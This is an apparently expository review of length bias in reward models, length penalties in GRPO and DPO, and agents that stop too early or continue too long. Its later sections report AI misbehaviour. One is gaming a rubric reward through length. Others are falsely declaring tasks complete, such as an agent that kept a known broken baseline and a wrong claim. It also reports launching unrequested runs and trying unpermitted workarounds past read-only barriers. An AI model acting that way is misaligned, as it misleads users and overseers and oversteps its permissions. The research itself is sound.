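A reward score may penalise length even when no one has added a length penalty. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward score fell with length even among correct answers, from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for those just short of the limit. The researchers removed this bias to different degrees and trained a model on each version. Responses became 35% shorter with the bias left in and 34% longer with it fully removed, while intermediate settings gave changes of −4% and +13%. The model had learned to change the length of its responses because length affected the score, not because shorter or longer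 responses were more correct in themselves.

### When a penalty removes waste

A length penalty works well when short and long attempts at a question are equally likely to succeed, but it is risky on questions where most attempts fail. Suppose GRPO draws four responses to a question, three of 500 tokens and one of 4,000, and the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. The table shows each response's reward minus the group's average, before any division by the standard deviation.

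| Which answers are right | Each short response | The long response |
|---|---|---|
| All four | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| Only the long one | −0.16 | +0.49 |
| None | +0.09 | −0.26 |

When all four attempts are correct, the long attempt's extra 3,500 tokens are unnecessary, and training discourages them. When only the long attempt is correct, the reward for its correct answer outweighs the length penalty. But when all four fail, they differ only in length, so training rewards the shortest. A model trained on many questions beyond its ability can therefore learn to give up early.

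Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. The odd one out in all three rows then has an advantage of either 1.7 or −1.7, and reducing the penalty does not help, because the division scales it back up. Suppose that long attempts at a hard question succeed one time in 20 and short ones never do. With a penalty of only 0.001 per 1,000 tokens, a long attempt earns 0.046 on average, while a short one earns slightly less than zero. But if each group contains one long attempt, every attempt fails in 19 groups out of 20, and each of those groups pushes the model away from the long attempt as strongly as the one successful group pushes towards it. Training would teach the model to stop early even though continuing earns a higher average reward.

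One remedy is to apply the length penalty only to correct answers. If every attempt in a group fails, the scores are then identical and the model learns nothing about length from that group. Long correct answers can still score lower than short ones, in which case training discourages a response that solved the problem. Li and colleagues mention this as a known fault of combining length penalties with GRPO. The model may learn to be brief only on easy questions if it can tell them from hard ones; otherwise, it may also become brief on questions that need more work.

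The right penalty per token also depends on the kind of question. When Liu and Wang cut reasoning short after ten identical answers, accuracy stayed about the same on factual questions but fell sharply on AIME problems. A single penalty that removed wasted reasoning on factual questions could therefore make the model stop too soon on AIME problems.

A penalty can also remove checks that are worth making. If a 1,000-token check catches a mistake in one answer out of 20, it raises accuracy by at most five percentage points, so a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens will discourage it. That is sensible if tokens are expensive and mistakes do little harm. For a medical calculation, or for an agent that might leave a job half done, the same check could be well worth the extra tokens.

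## Why training on human preferences makes responses longer

Training a language model against a reward model tends to make its responses longer, even when nobody asks for longer ones. When people compare two responses, they choose the longer one slightly more often. The reward model learns from these choices to score longer responses higher generally, so the language model can raise its score by stopping later.

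### From a slight preference to much longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that found a preference for longer responses in three sets of comparisons. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, which contains human judgements of answers to general questions, and in 59.6% of pairs in Stack, which ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. The figure was 63.1% in RLCD, which consists of dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply.

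Even a small preference for longer answers can have a large effect once training optimises for it. Suppose a reward model learned only one thing from WebGPT, that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. It would score the longer answer 0.23 points higher. If a language model started out equally likely to give a short or a long answer, the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ would give the long one 99% of the time.

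The three reward models relied heavily on length. When each scored eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT model predicted people's choices only 61.5% of the time, not much better than always picking the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues traced the increase in length to the pairs of responses that are easy for a reward model to learn. On most pairs, the reward models never became confident about which response was better. On the rest, they mostly scored the longer response higher, and their most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter response was labelled better. Length is easier to learn than quality, so a few easy pairs can dominate the result of training.

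The researchers then trained Llama-7B models against these reward models with PPO. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they compared the scores of answers of similar length before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

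Their best-known result came from replacing the reward model with a formula that measured only length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{|y|}{L} - 1 \right|$$

Here $L$ is a target for the length $|y|$, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. AI judges compared the trained models' answers with answers from the model before reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, the model trained only for length won 56% of the time, and the one trained with the reward model won 58%. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%.

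Length alone did not produce these wins. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained for length won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to add descriptive detail to reach the target length. The AI judges may also have favoured longer answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the reward models added little than that longer answers were better.

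### Length bias in current reward models

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models, with partial success. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. The first column of figures below is for responses to many different prompts, and the second is for 64 responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

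| Reward model | Correlation of score with length, across prompts | Correlation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The two columns come from different test sets, but the gap also appears within one set, where the average size of the correlation was 0.32 across prompts and 0.10 within them. A correlation across prompts can arise because some questions call for answers that are both longer and better. The correlation within a prompt matters more for learning when to stop, because a model in training benefits from writing more only if a longer answer to the same question scores higher.

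Some recent reward models have the opposite bias and favor shorter answers. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems, about 184 words long, with correct answers of about 171 words. They also had a language model expand the correct answers to about 477 words. DeBERTa scored the correct answer higher 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was padded. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rate fell from 81% with concise answers to 56% with padded ones. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but it should not be large enough to make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

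A weak correlation can still produce much longer responses. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against Skywork-Llama-8B, which has the lowest correlation across prompts in the table. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, ordinary GRPO raised the score from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled the average response from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Rescaling the reward to favour shorter responses raised the score to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require longer responses. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO lowered the score on another test, AlpacaEval, from 40.1 to 33.9, while responses grew from 737 tokens to 1,993.

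Responses can also grow when the score comes from a checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer responses met more of the items that required something to be present, but length was essentially unrelated to whether responses met items that required something to be absent. These are correlations. Longer responses probably met more of the first kind of item because each additional paragraph is another chance to include something on the list, though it is also another chance to make a false claim.

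### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

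where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Each term with $\beta$ acts as an implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the response more probable. The loss falls as the preferred response's implicit reward rises above the rejected one's.

The effect on EOS is easiest to see when one response is the beginning of the other. Suppose people preferred "Yes." with an explanation to "Yes." alone. The tokens of "Yes." contribute equally to both terms, so they cancel. Training therefore raises the probability of the explanation after "Yes." and lowers the probability of EOS at that point. If people had preferred the short reply, training would do the reverse.

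A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a long response can change the loss more than a short one. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 100-token response gains 1 nat and a 200-token response gains 2. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO is sensitive to length in this way, and reports that a modified version shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance.

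Training lengthens responses by much more than the length difference in the preference data. In the dialogue data used in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024), preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model produced responses about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than was typical of the training data. Lower values of $\beta$, which let the model drift further from the reference model, made responses even longer.

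To counter this, Park and colleagues subtracted $\alpha |y|$ from the reward that DPO implicitly maximises, where $\alpha$ is a price per token. Working through the same derivation adds one term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha |y_w| - \alpha |y_l| \right)$$

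The new term changes how much the model learns from each pair. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so without the term every pair would have a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens longer has a weight of 0.27, because length already accounts for part of the preference. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73, because people chose it even though it was shorter.

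This brought lengths much closer to those from before DPO, with no statistically significant change in how often GPT-4 preferred the responses. A strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.5$), which holds the whole model close to its starting point, could also keep responses short, but at the same average length the new term gave win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries.

Repeating preference training can make a bias worse. In online preference learning, the model generates new pairs of responses in each round, a reward model or the language model itself picks the better response in each pair, and training continues on those choices. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that features the labelling favours accumulate from round to round. The paper's method keeps the mix of preferred features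 close to that of the original human data, and it reduced length bias although it was not designed to.

### Taking length out of the reward model

The most direct remedy is to balance the data. Suppose the preferred response is about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200. The developer discards 100 of the 300 pairs, which leaves equal numbers of each, and then does the same for every other difference in length.

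Singhal and colleagues found that the results varied widely across datasets. On WebGPT, balancing changed the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13 but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing worked best on Stack, where answers after PPO with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and won 57% of comparisons with answers from standard PPO.

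Developers can create new response pairs instead of discarding existing ones. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs that separate differences in content from differences in verbosity.

Another approach gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Both are weighted sums of the same hidden state. Training pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero, while making the length score track length as closely as possible. ODIN, an early method of this kind, suppresses the influence of length for every prompt.

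But length is sometimes part of quality. A request to explain something to a five-year-old may need a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy may not. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, therefore added a third output, which reads the prompt and sets how much the length score should count:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality}(x, y) + w(x) \times \text{length}(x, y)$$

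They compared this adaptive version with a standard reward model and two other corrections on WebGPT. A failure in the table means the reward model disagreed with the human choice. The last column gives the average answer length after PPO, which started from a model averaging 198 tokens per answer.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Failures where people preferred the longer answer | Failures on the other pairs | Tokens per answer |
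|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 228 |

Data balancing and ODIN more than doubled the failures on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. Part of that increase is unavoidable. Bu and colleagues grouped the pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the longer one would never fail in the first group and always fail in the second. Making that model rely less on length would add failures to the first group. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that these corrections removed something useful.

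The adaptive version avoided that fall, but its advantage over the standard reward model was only one percentage point. After PPO, GPT-4o preferred the adaptive version's answers to the standard model's in 37% of comparisons and preferred the standard model's in 28%. Against the standard model, ODIN's answers won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, and the balanced-data model's won 25% and lost 45%.

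*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether five AI judges value completeness or mere length. Some pairs contained an answer and a padded version of it, while others contained a complete answer and a shorter one with part of the content missing. Three judges favoured the padded answers, while Claude leaned slightly against them. But all five could recognise the complete answer when the other left something out, with accuracy between 88% and 100% for the four whose figures the paper discusses in detail. A judge can therefore prefer padding and still be able to recognise completeness, and a correction that treats every extra token alike will weaken both the preference and the ability.

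### Rewarding brevity only in good responses

A developer can leave the reward model alone and correct for length during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues found that fixed penalties per token, which can reward a bad answer for being short, made responses shrink quickly and performance collapse at every strength they tried. Their alternative, GR³ (group relative reward rescaling), multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

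$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \, |y_i| / \bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the responses to the same prompt, and the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.33. Suppose a response of average length becomes half as long with no change in quality. Its rescaled reward rises by about 0.10 if its original reward was 0.9, but by only about 0.01 if it was 0.1. Shortening a response therefore adds little to its reward unless the response is good. The method also compares each response's length with the average for its prompt, which is higher when the prompt calls for long responses.

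They chose $\alpha$ by testing values early in training and taking the largest value that almost always gave a top-scoring response of average length an advantage of at least zero. This method kept Qwen3-8B's responses at 1,178 tokens. During training, responses first got longer as they improved, then got shorter.

The safeguard covers only responses of average length. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (September 2026) point out that a good but long response can still get a negative advantage. In open-ended tasks the responses in a group often have similar scores, so a small adjustment for length can change which ones training encourages. When they applied GR³ to stored groups of responses, 11.7% of the advantages changed sign, compared with only 0.3% when they first converted the same scores to pass or fail.

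QGLAS (quality-gated length advantage shaping) first computes every advantage from quality alone. It then finds the average length of the responses with positive advantages and adds a bonus to the advantages of those shorter than this average. All other advantages stay unchanged. The bonus is larger when the good responses are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better.

The following example has four responses averaging 500 tokens. The advantages leave out the division by the standard deviation.

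| Quality reward | Tokens | Advantage from quality alone | With GR³ | With QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 800 | +0.075 | −0.024 | +0.075 |
| 0.75 | 400 | +0.025 | +0.046 | +0.025 plus a bonus |
| 0.70 | 300 | −0.025 | +0.037 | −0.025 |
| 0.65 | 500 | −0.075 | −0.059 | −0.075 |

GR³ makes the best response less likely because it is long and a below-average one more likely because it is short. QGLAS keeps the direction of every update and adds extra reinforcement only for the 400-token response. GR³'s trade-off could be sensible if tokens are expensive, since the best response is twice as long as the next best and only slightly better. QGLAS prevents that trade-off in any single update because it is designed to put quality first.

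Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with both methods and averaged the scores over three tests of instruction following, difficult requests and creative writing.

| Training | Average score | Average tokens, including reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 3,792 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 |

QGLAS made responses about a third shorter than training on quality alone did, and kept the whole gain in the average score. With a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, it kept 98% of the gain. Qwen's average combines a rise in its creative writing score, from 16.5 to 50.5, with a fall in its instruction-following score, from 29.2 to 26.0. Most of that fall also occurred with the quality reward alone, so the length bonus was not its main cause.

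### What else changes when responses get shorter

Penalizing length can strengthen another bias, such as overconfidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, where it must produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

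Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. The reward model probably contributed to the rise in confidence. Fein and colleagues had found that when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", this reward model was 27 percentage points less likely to score it above a wrong one. Dropping such a phrase shortens the response and raises its score. It is less clear whether overconfidence contributed to the wrong answers, since shorter responses also leave less room to work out the right one.

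A correction can look successful on the measure it targets and still fail in use. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts a reward model's output scores for length. It cut the average correlation between length and score across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four recent reward models ended up favouring shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward bias. None reported enough about the trained model's other behaviour to show that its method had removed one bias without strengthening another.

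Instructions to be brief can also have hidden drawbacks, although they change only the prefix and not the model. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt, or standing instructions, of its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be verbose. This made it better at hard problems, but it also used more tokens. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the new line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail.

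Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says that the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Two unrelated changes to Claude Code had also caused complaints that spring, so the complaints alone do not show how much harm the word limits did. Anthropic does not explain why the limits did harm. The text between tool calls may have helped the model, for example by recording what the last result meant and what to try next. The instruction made an exception for tasks that needed more detail, but only in the final response, not in the text between tool calls.

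## Agents that end their turn too early or too late

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, sometimes over hundreds of steps. When a chat model stops too soon, the user can ask for more. An agent often works unattended, so the person who set the task may discover hours later that it stopped after ten minutes.

### How an agent ends its work

A harness can treat any response without a tool call as the end of the job, as the basic loop in Anthropic's documentation does. The model can then stop by accident. If it writes "The files are in place, and next I will add the tests" but doesn't call a tool, the harness returns that message as the final response, and the model never writes the tests.

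Other harnesses provide a tool such as "finish", and the job is complete only when the model calls it. A message without a tool call leaves the job open, but nothing more happens until someone replies. If the harness has no reply to send, the run ends anyway.

At every step, the model can either continue or end the job, and the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose a task takes 180 steps and the model has a 0.5% chance of wrongly ending the job at each one. The chance that it gets to the end is

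$$0.995^{180} \approx 0.41$$

so it abandons the task in 59% of runs. Wrongly continuing costs much less. If the model has only a 50% chance of stopping at each step once the task is done, it takes one unnecessary step on average. Even with a 10% chance, it takes nine. An agent that made both mistakes equally often would therefore seem mainly to stop too early. Extra steps are cheap, however, only if they do no damage and the agent does eventually stop.

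### Stopping before the task is done

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) measured early stopping on 104 programming tasks. In each task, the agent starts with an empty workspace and a description of an existing Python library, and must rebuild the library. The descriptions average about 18,800 tokens. The score is the share of the original library's tests that the new version passes. The agent can't see these tests and has no step limit.

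The benchmark defines early termination as calling the "finish" tool in fewer than 100 steps. It separately counts runs in which the agent never calls "finish", either because it stopped to wait for a user or because it ran out of time.

| Model | Called "finish" early | Never called "finish" | Average steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
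| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |

GPT-5 typically did part of the work and then asked whether to proceed. Asking is reasonable in a chat, where the user can say yes, but nobody was there to answer in these runs. Apart from the runs that timed out, both kinds of ending are premature stopping, because the model ended its turn with the task unfinished.

Qwen3-Thinking more often declared the work complete. The researchers suggest that it concluded from its reasoning that the code worked, without running it. The model made about 30 tool calls per task, compared with about 85 for Claude Sonnet 4, which is consistent with their explanation but is not a test of it.

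The 100-step threshold measures effort. An agent can take far more than 100 steps and still leave the work incomplete, while a small library may need fewer. Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early by this definition, yet it passed every test for only five of the 104 libraries. It called "finish" on nearly all the others too, though without the tests it had no easy way to find out what was missing. Taking more steps didn't guarantee a better result either. Kimi K2 averaged 275 steps and scored 22.7%. But when the researchers limited the number of steps, scores rose steadily as the limit went from 50 to 200, so stopping before 200 steps did lower scores.

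Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 scientific research tasks, each running from a first idea to a written report. An AI judge labeled the failures in 800 runs using 45 categories. Stopping early and two related categories, settling for small local improvements and clinging to a failed approach, together accounted for only about 3% of the failures.

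In the most common failure, which could also count as stopping too soon, the agent found a critical problem when it reviewed its own work and then submitted its conclusion unchanged. This happened in 82.5% of runs. One agent discovered that its baseline, the simple method it was comparing its own against, was broken. Changing one line of code would have fixed it, but the agent left it broken and opened its abstract with the wrong claim.

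Early stopping in research agents is therefore either rare or very common, depending on whether a finished report with a known flaw counts as stopping early. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in their labels for this group of failures than in the rest, because assigning them requires judging the agent's reasoning.

### Context anxiety

Some models stop early, apparently because they misjudge how much room is left in the context window. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the models have feelings.

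Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Cognition found the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it approached its context limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

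Cognition fixed this by enabling a version of the model with a one-million-token context window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally again. Its usable space was still limited, so the improvement probably came from a change in the apparent limit.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own harness for long coding jobs. When a context window fills up, a harness usually compacts the conversation, replacing the older part with a summary so that the same agent can continue. With Sonnet 4.5, compaction was not enough to prevent early stopping, so Anthropic switched to context resets, in which the harness starts a new agent with an empty window and gives it notes from the previous one. Resets solved the problem but used more time and tokens, and the new agent's work depended on the quality of the notes.

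Anthropic dropped the resets when it moved to Claude Opus 4.5, which it says had largely lost the tendency. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* instead describes the behaviour as gone and the resets as "dead weight". Neither account gives figures.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured context anxiety in puzzles that the model had to solve in a single response. They gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. The longest solutions took 4,095 moves, still well within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then checked the six models' reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete.

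Such statements accompanied 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the model best known for context anxiety in long coding jobs, yet it showed little of it here, so the puzzle results may be weak evidence about agents.

After each response, Igbinedion and colleagues also asked the model how many tokens the response had taken. When the model had written that it lacked room, its estimate was about 24% too high. Otherwise it was about 19% too low. The researchers conclude that models give up partly because they overestimate the length of the task. But they collected the estimates after the responses, so the correlation does not show that a high estimate caused the model to give up.

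When Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct solutions that contained no such statements, context anxiety fell by more than half. At least some of the failures therefore came from a habit that training could change rather than an inability to solve the puzzle.

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models from late 2026 a tool for compacting their own history and warned them when the context was nearly full. One test had 90 questions about US government finances that required searching a large collection of documents. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually compacted the history and kept working.

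Opus 5.5 used the compaction tool in only 4% of tasks, while the others used it in 42% to 53%. With small context limits, it also scored lower than it did in a harness that compacted automatically, which suggests that it answered some tasks too soon. But the limit in this experiment was real, and a model that does not compact its history has good reason to answer before the window fills. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, hurried because it underestimated how much context it had left.

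### Reports of stopping against instructions

Some people who give Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult jobs report that the models still stop early. They say the models skip large parts of a task despite instructions to be thorough. Sometimes a model checks its stopping condition, finds that it is not met, and stops anyway with a weak excuse. Opus 4.5 often did this shortly before its context window filled, while Opus 4.6 could stop long before it filled its window of one million tokens.

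These are personal observations, with no count of how often the models stopped early and no controlled comparison. They come from different tasks and harnesses than Anthropic's tests, so both accounts could be accurate. Users have proposed several explanations, but none is confirmed.

In reinforcement learning, a length penalty that suits short training tasks may teach a model to stop when progress slows, even on a long job where the user may want it to keep going for small improvements. Devoto and colleagues suggest a related effect in Kimi K3, whose developers penalised overly long runs. Without an instruction to wait, the model first compacted its history when only about 29% of a 128,000-token budget was in use, compared with 84% with the instruction. However, compacting early is not the same as stopping early, and they did not test the effect of training.

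Incomplete checking could make a length penalty more harmful. Suppose a task has ten parts but the scoring program checks only four. A model that completes only those four gets full marks for correctness, and with a length penalty it scores higher than a model that completes all ten. The model can't identify the checked parts in advance, but it can learn to skip harder parts if the program checks easier ones more often.

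Another possibility is that some training harnesses ended a run when the context window was full. A model trained in them would learn to finish before that point, and might keep doing so in a harness that compacts the history. This would explain why Opus 4.5 stopped near its limit, but it explains Opus 4.6's much earlier stops only if the model learned the habit with shorter windows and kept it with longer ones.

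Training models to break out of endless loops might also have taught them to stop when they work for a while without visible progress. That would fit reports of models that stopped after a few failed attempts to improve a result, then made further progress when the user told them to continue.

Early stopping could also reflect ordinary unreliability, because a single wrong decision to stop ends the whole job. Some evidence against this explanation is that users say models stop early even with very explicit instructions, and that they rarely see models being unreasonably thorough. But extra thoroughness is easy to overlook, since the job still gets finished and costs only slightly more.

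When several agents work on a project in turn, the mistake of stopping too early can spread through their shared notes. If one agent finishes its own part and writes that the project is complete, the next agent has that claim in its prefix. Stopping is then a natural continuation, even if other evidence shows that work remains.

Some users instead point to pretraining. Stories and reports tend to wind down after a long effort, and a model may reproduce that pattern. Most training texts are also much shorter than a modern context window, so the training data contains few examples of work that continues for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

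One user describes the opposite tendency in Opus 4.6. The user asked for a script, planning to run it on another machine, but the model began preparing to launch it. In another conversation, the user said they were busy and signed off, and the model treated this as permission to rerun an analysis. The instructions were somewhat ambiguous in both cases. Developers may have trained models to act more readily because earlier agents gave up so often.

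The same model could end its turn too late in some situations and too early in others. Starting an unrequested analysis and declaring a large job finished are different decisions, and training can reward acting quickly in one situation and stopping early in another. To separate the possible causes, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without a length penalty, or with and without compaction, and compare where they stop on long jobs.

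### Working on after the task is solved

An agent can also continue for too long. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In a "termination miss", the agent keeps taking steps after it has completed the task. In a "step loop", it repeats earlier steps without a good reason.

*Termination Lag* (2026) measured how long coding agents continue after solving a task, across five models, three benchmarks and two agent frameworks. In the main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a successful run came after the first correct version of the code. The agents spent most of those steps checking the result and exploring the code. In some runs, a later edit broke a correct solution.

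Not all of these steps are wasted. The researchers could identify the first correct version because they had the final tests, but an agent has to do some checking to find out whether its code works. The same difficulty arises with reasoning models, which often write hundreds of tokens after reaching their final answer. Still, the results weaken the claim that agents rarely do too much. An agent that spends half its steps on a problem it has already solved may still seem reasonable to a user who sees only that it succeeded.

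### Continuing when only outside help can solve the problem

Sometimes an agent has good evidence that it cannot finish a task. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark that tests what agents do in this situation. It adds 12 kinds of obstacle to 102 code-repair tasks. The obstacles fall into four groups, which call for different responses.

| Obstacle | Example | Appropriate response |
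|---|---|---|
| A lasting barrier | The files are read-only | Check for a way around it within the rules, then ask for help |
| A limit on testing | The agent can't read the test files | Finish the repair and report that it is untested |
| A temporary fault | A command fails once | Try again and continue |
| A mistaken request | The reported bug is already gone | Check this and report it |

An agent fails the tasks with temporary faults if it gives up at the first error, and it fails the tasks with lasting barriers if it never gives up. Each run had a limit of 80 steps.

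For each lasting barrier, Chen and colleagues defined what the agent must have seen before it had enough evidence to stop. A single error was not enough. If the files were read-only, for example, the agent had to try an edit and be refused, and then either find that another account owned the files or fail to change their permissions. A program checked each run against these criteria and marked the step where the agent had enough evidence. Stopping before that step is premature, and continuing past it is over-persistence.

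They tested eight models in 19,371 runs. With a lasting barrier, the agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. Even so, they then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 33.5% of runs continued to the limit.

With the basic tools, an agent could already end the job and mark the result as unverified. In a second version of the experiment, Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a person, along with instructions on when to use it. Among pairs of runs with sufficient evidence in both versions, the share that continued to the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The average number of tool calls made after the evidence became sufficient fell from 38.9 to 17.5.

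The effect varied greatly between models. The first two columns of figures show the change after the researchers added the tool, and the last shows how often each model used it.

| Model | Runs that reached the limit (percentage points) | Calls after sufficient evidence | Runs with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | −73.3 | −45.0 | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −64.6 | −30.4 | 68.9% |
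| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −40.0 | −42.4 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −36.6 | −30.4 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0 | −8.9 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −6.8 | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | −0.2 | −4.2 | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −0.6 | −0.9 | 19.7% |

The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit even without the tool, and the Qwen models rarely did, because they usually ended the job and marked it as unverified. Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. That is plausible, but the differences between models show that a model can be good at coding without over-persisting.

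The experiment introduced the tool and the instructions together, so it can't separate their effects. The instructions may have mattered most, because they stated that handing over an unfinished task was acceptable. The tool also gave the model something specific to write when it was stuck, much as the word "Wait" gave a model a natural way to continue in budget forcing.

Agents that persist too long can do worse than waste steps. In a small share of runs with lasting barriers, agents tried workarounds they had no permission to use. Every such attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. The new tool cut the share of runs with these attempts from 3.89% to 0.68%.

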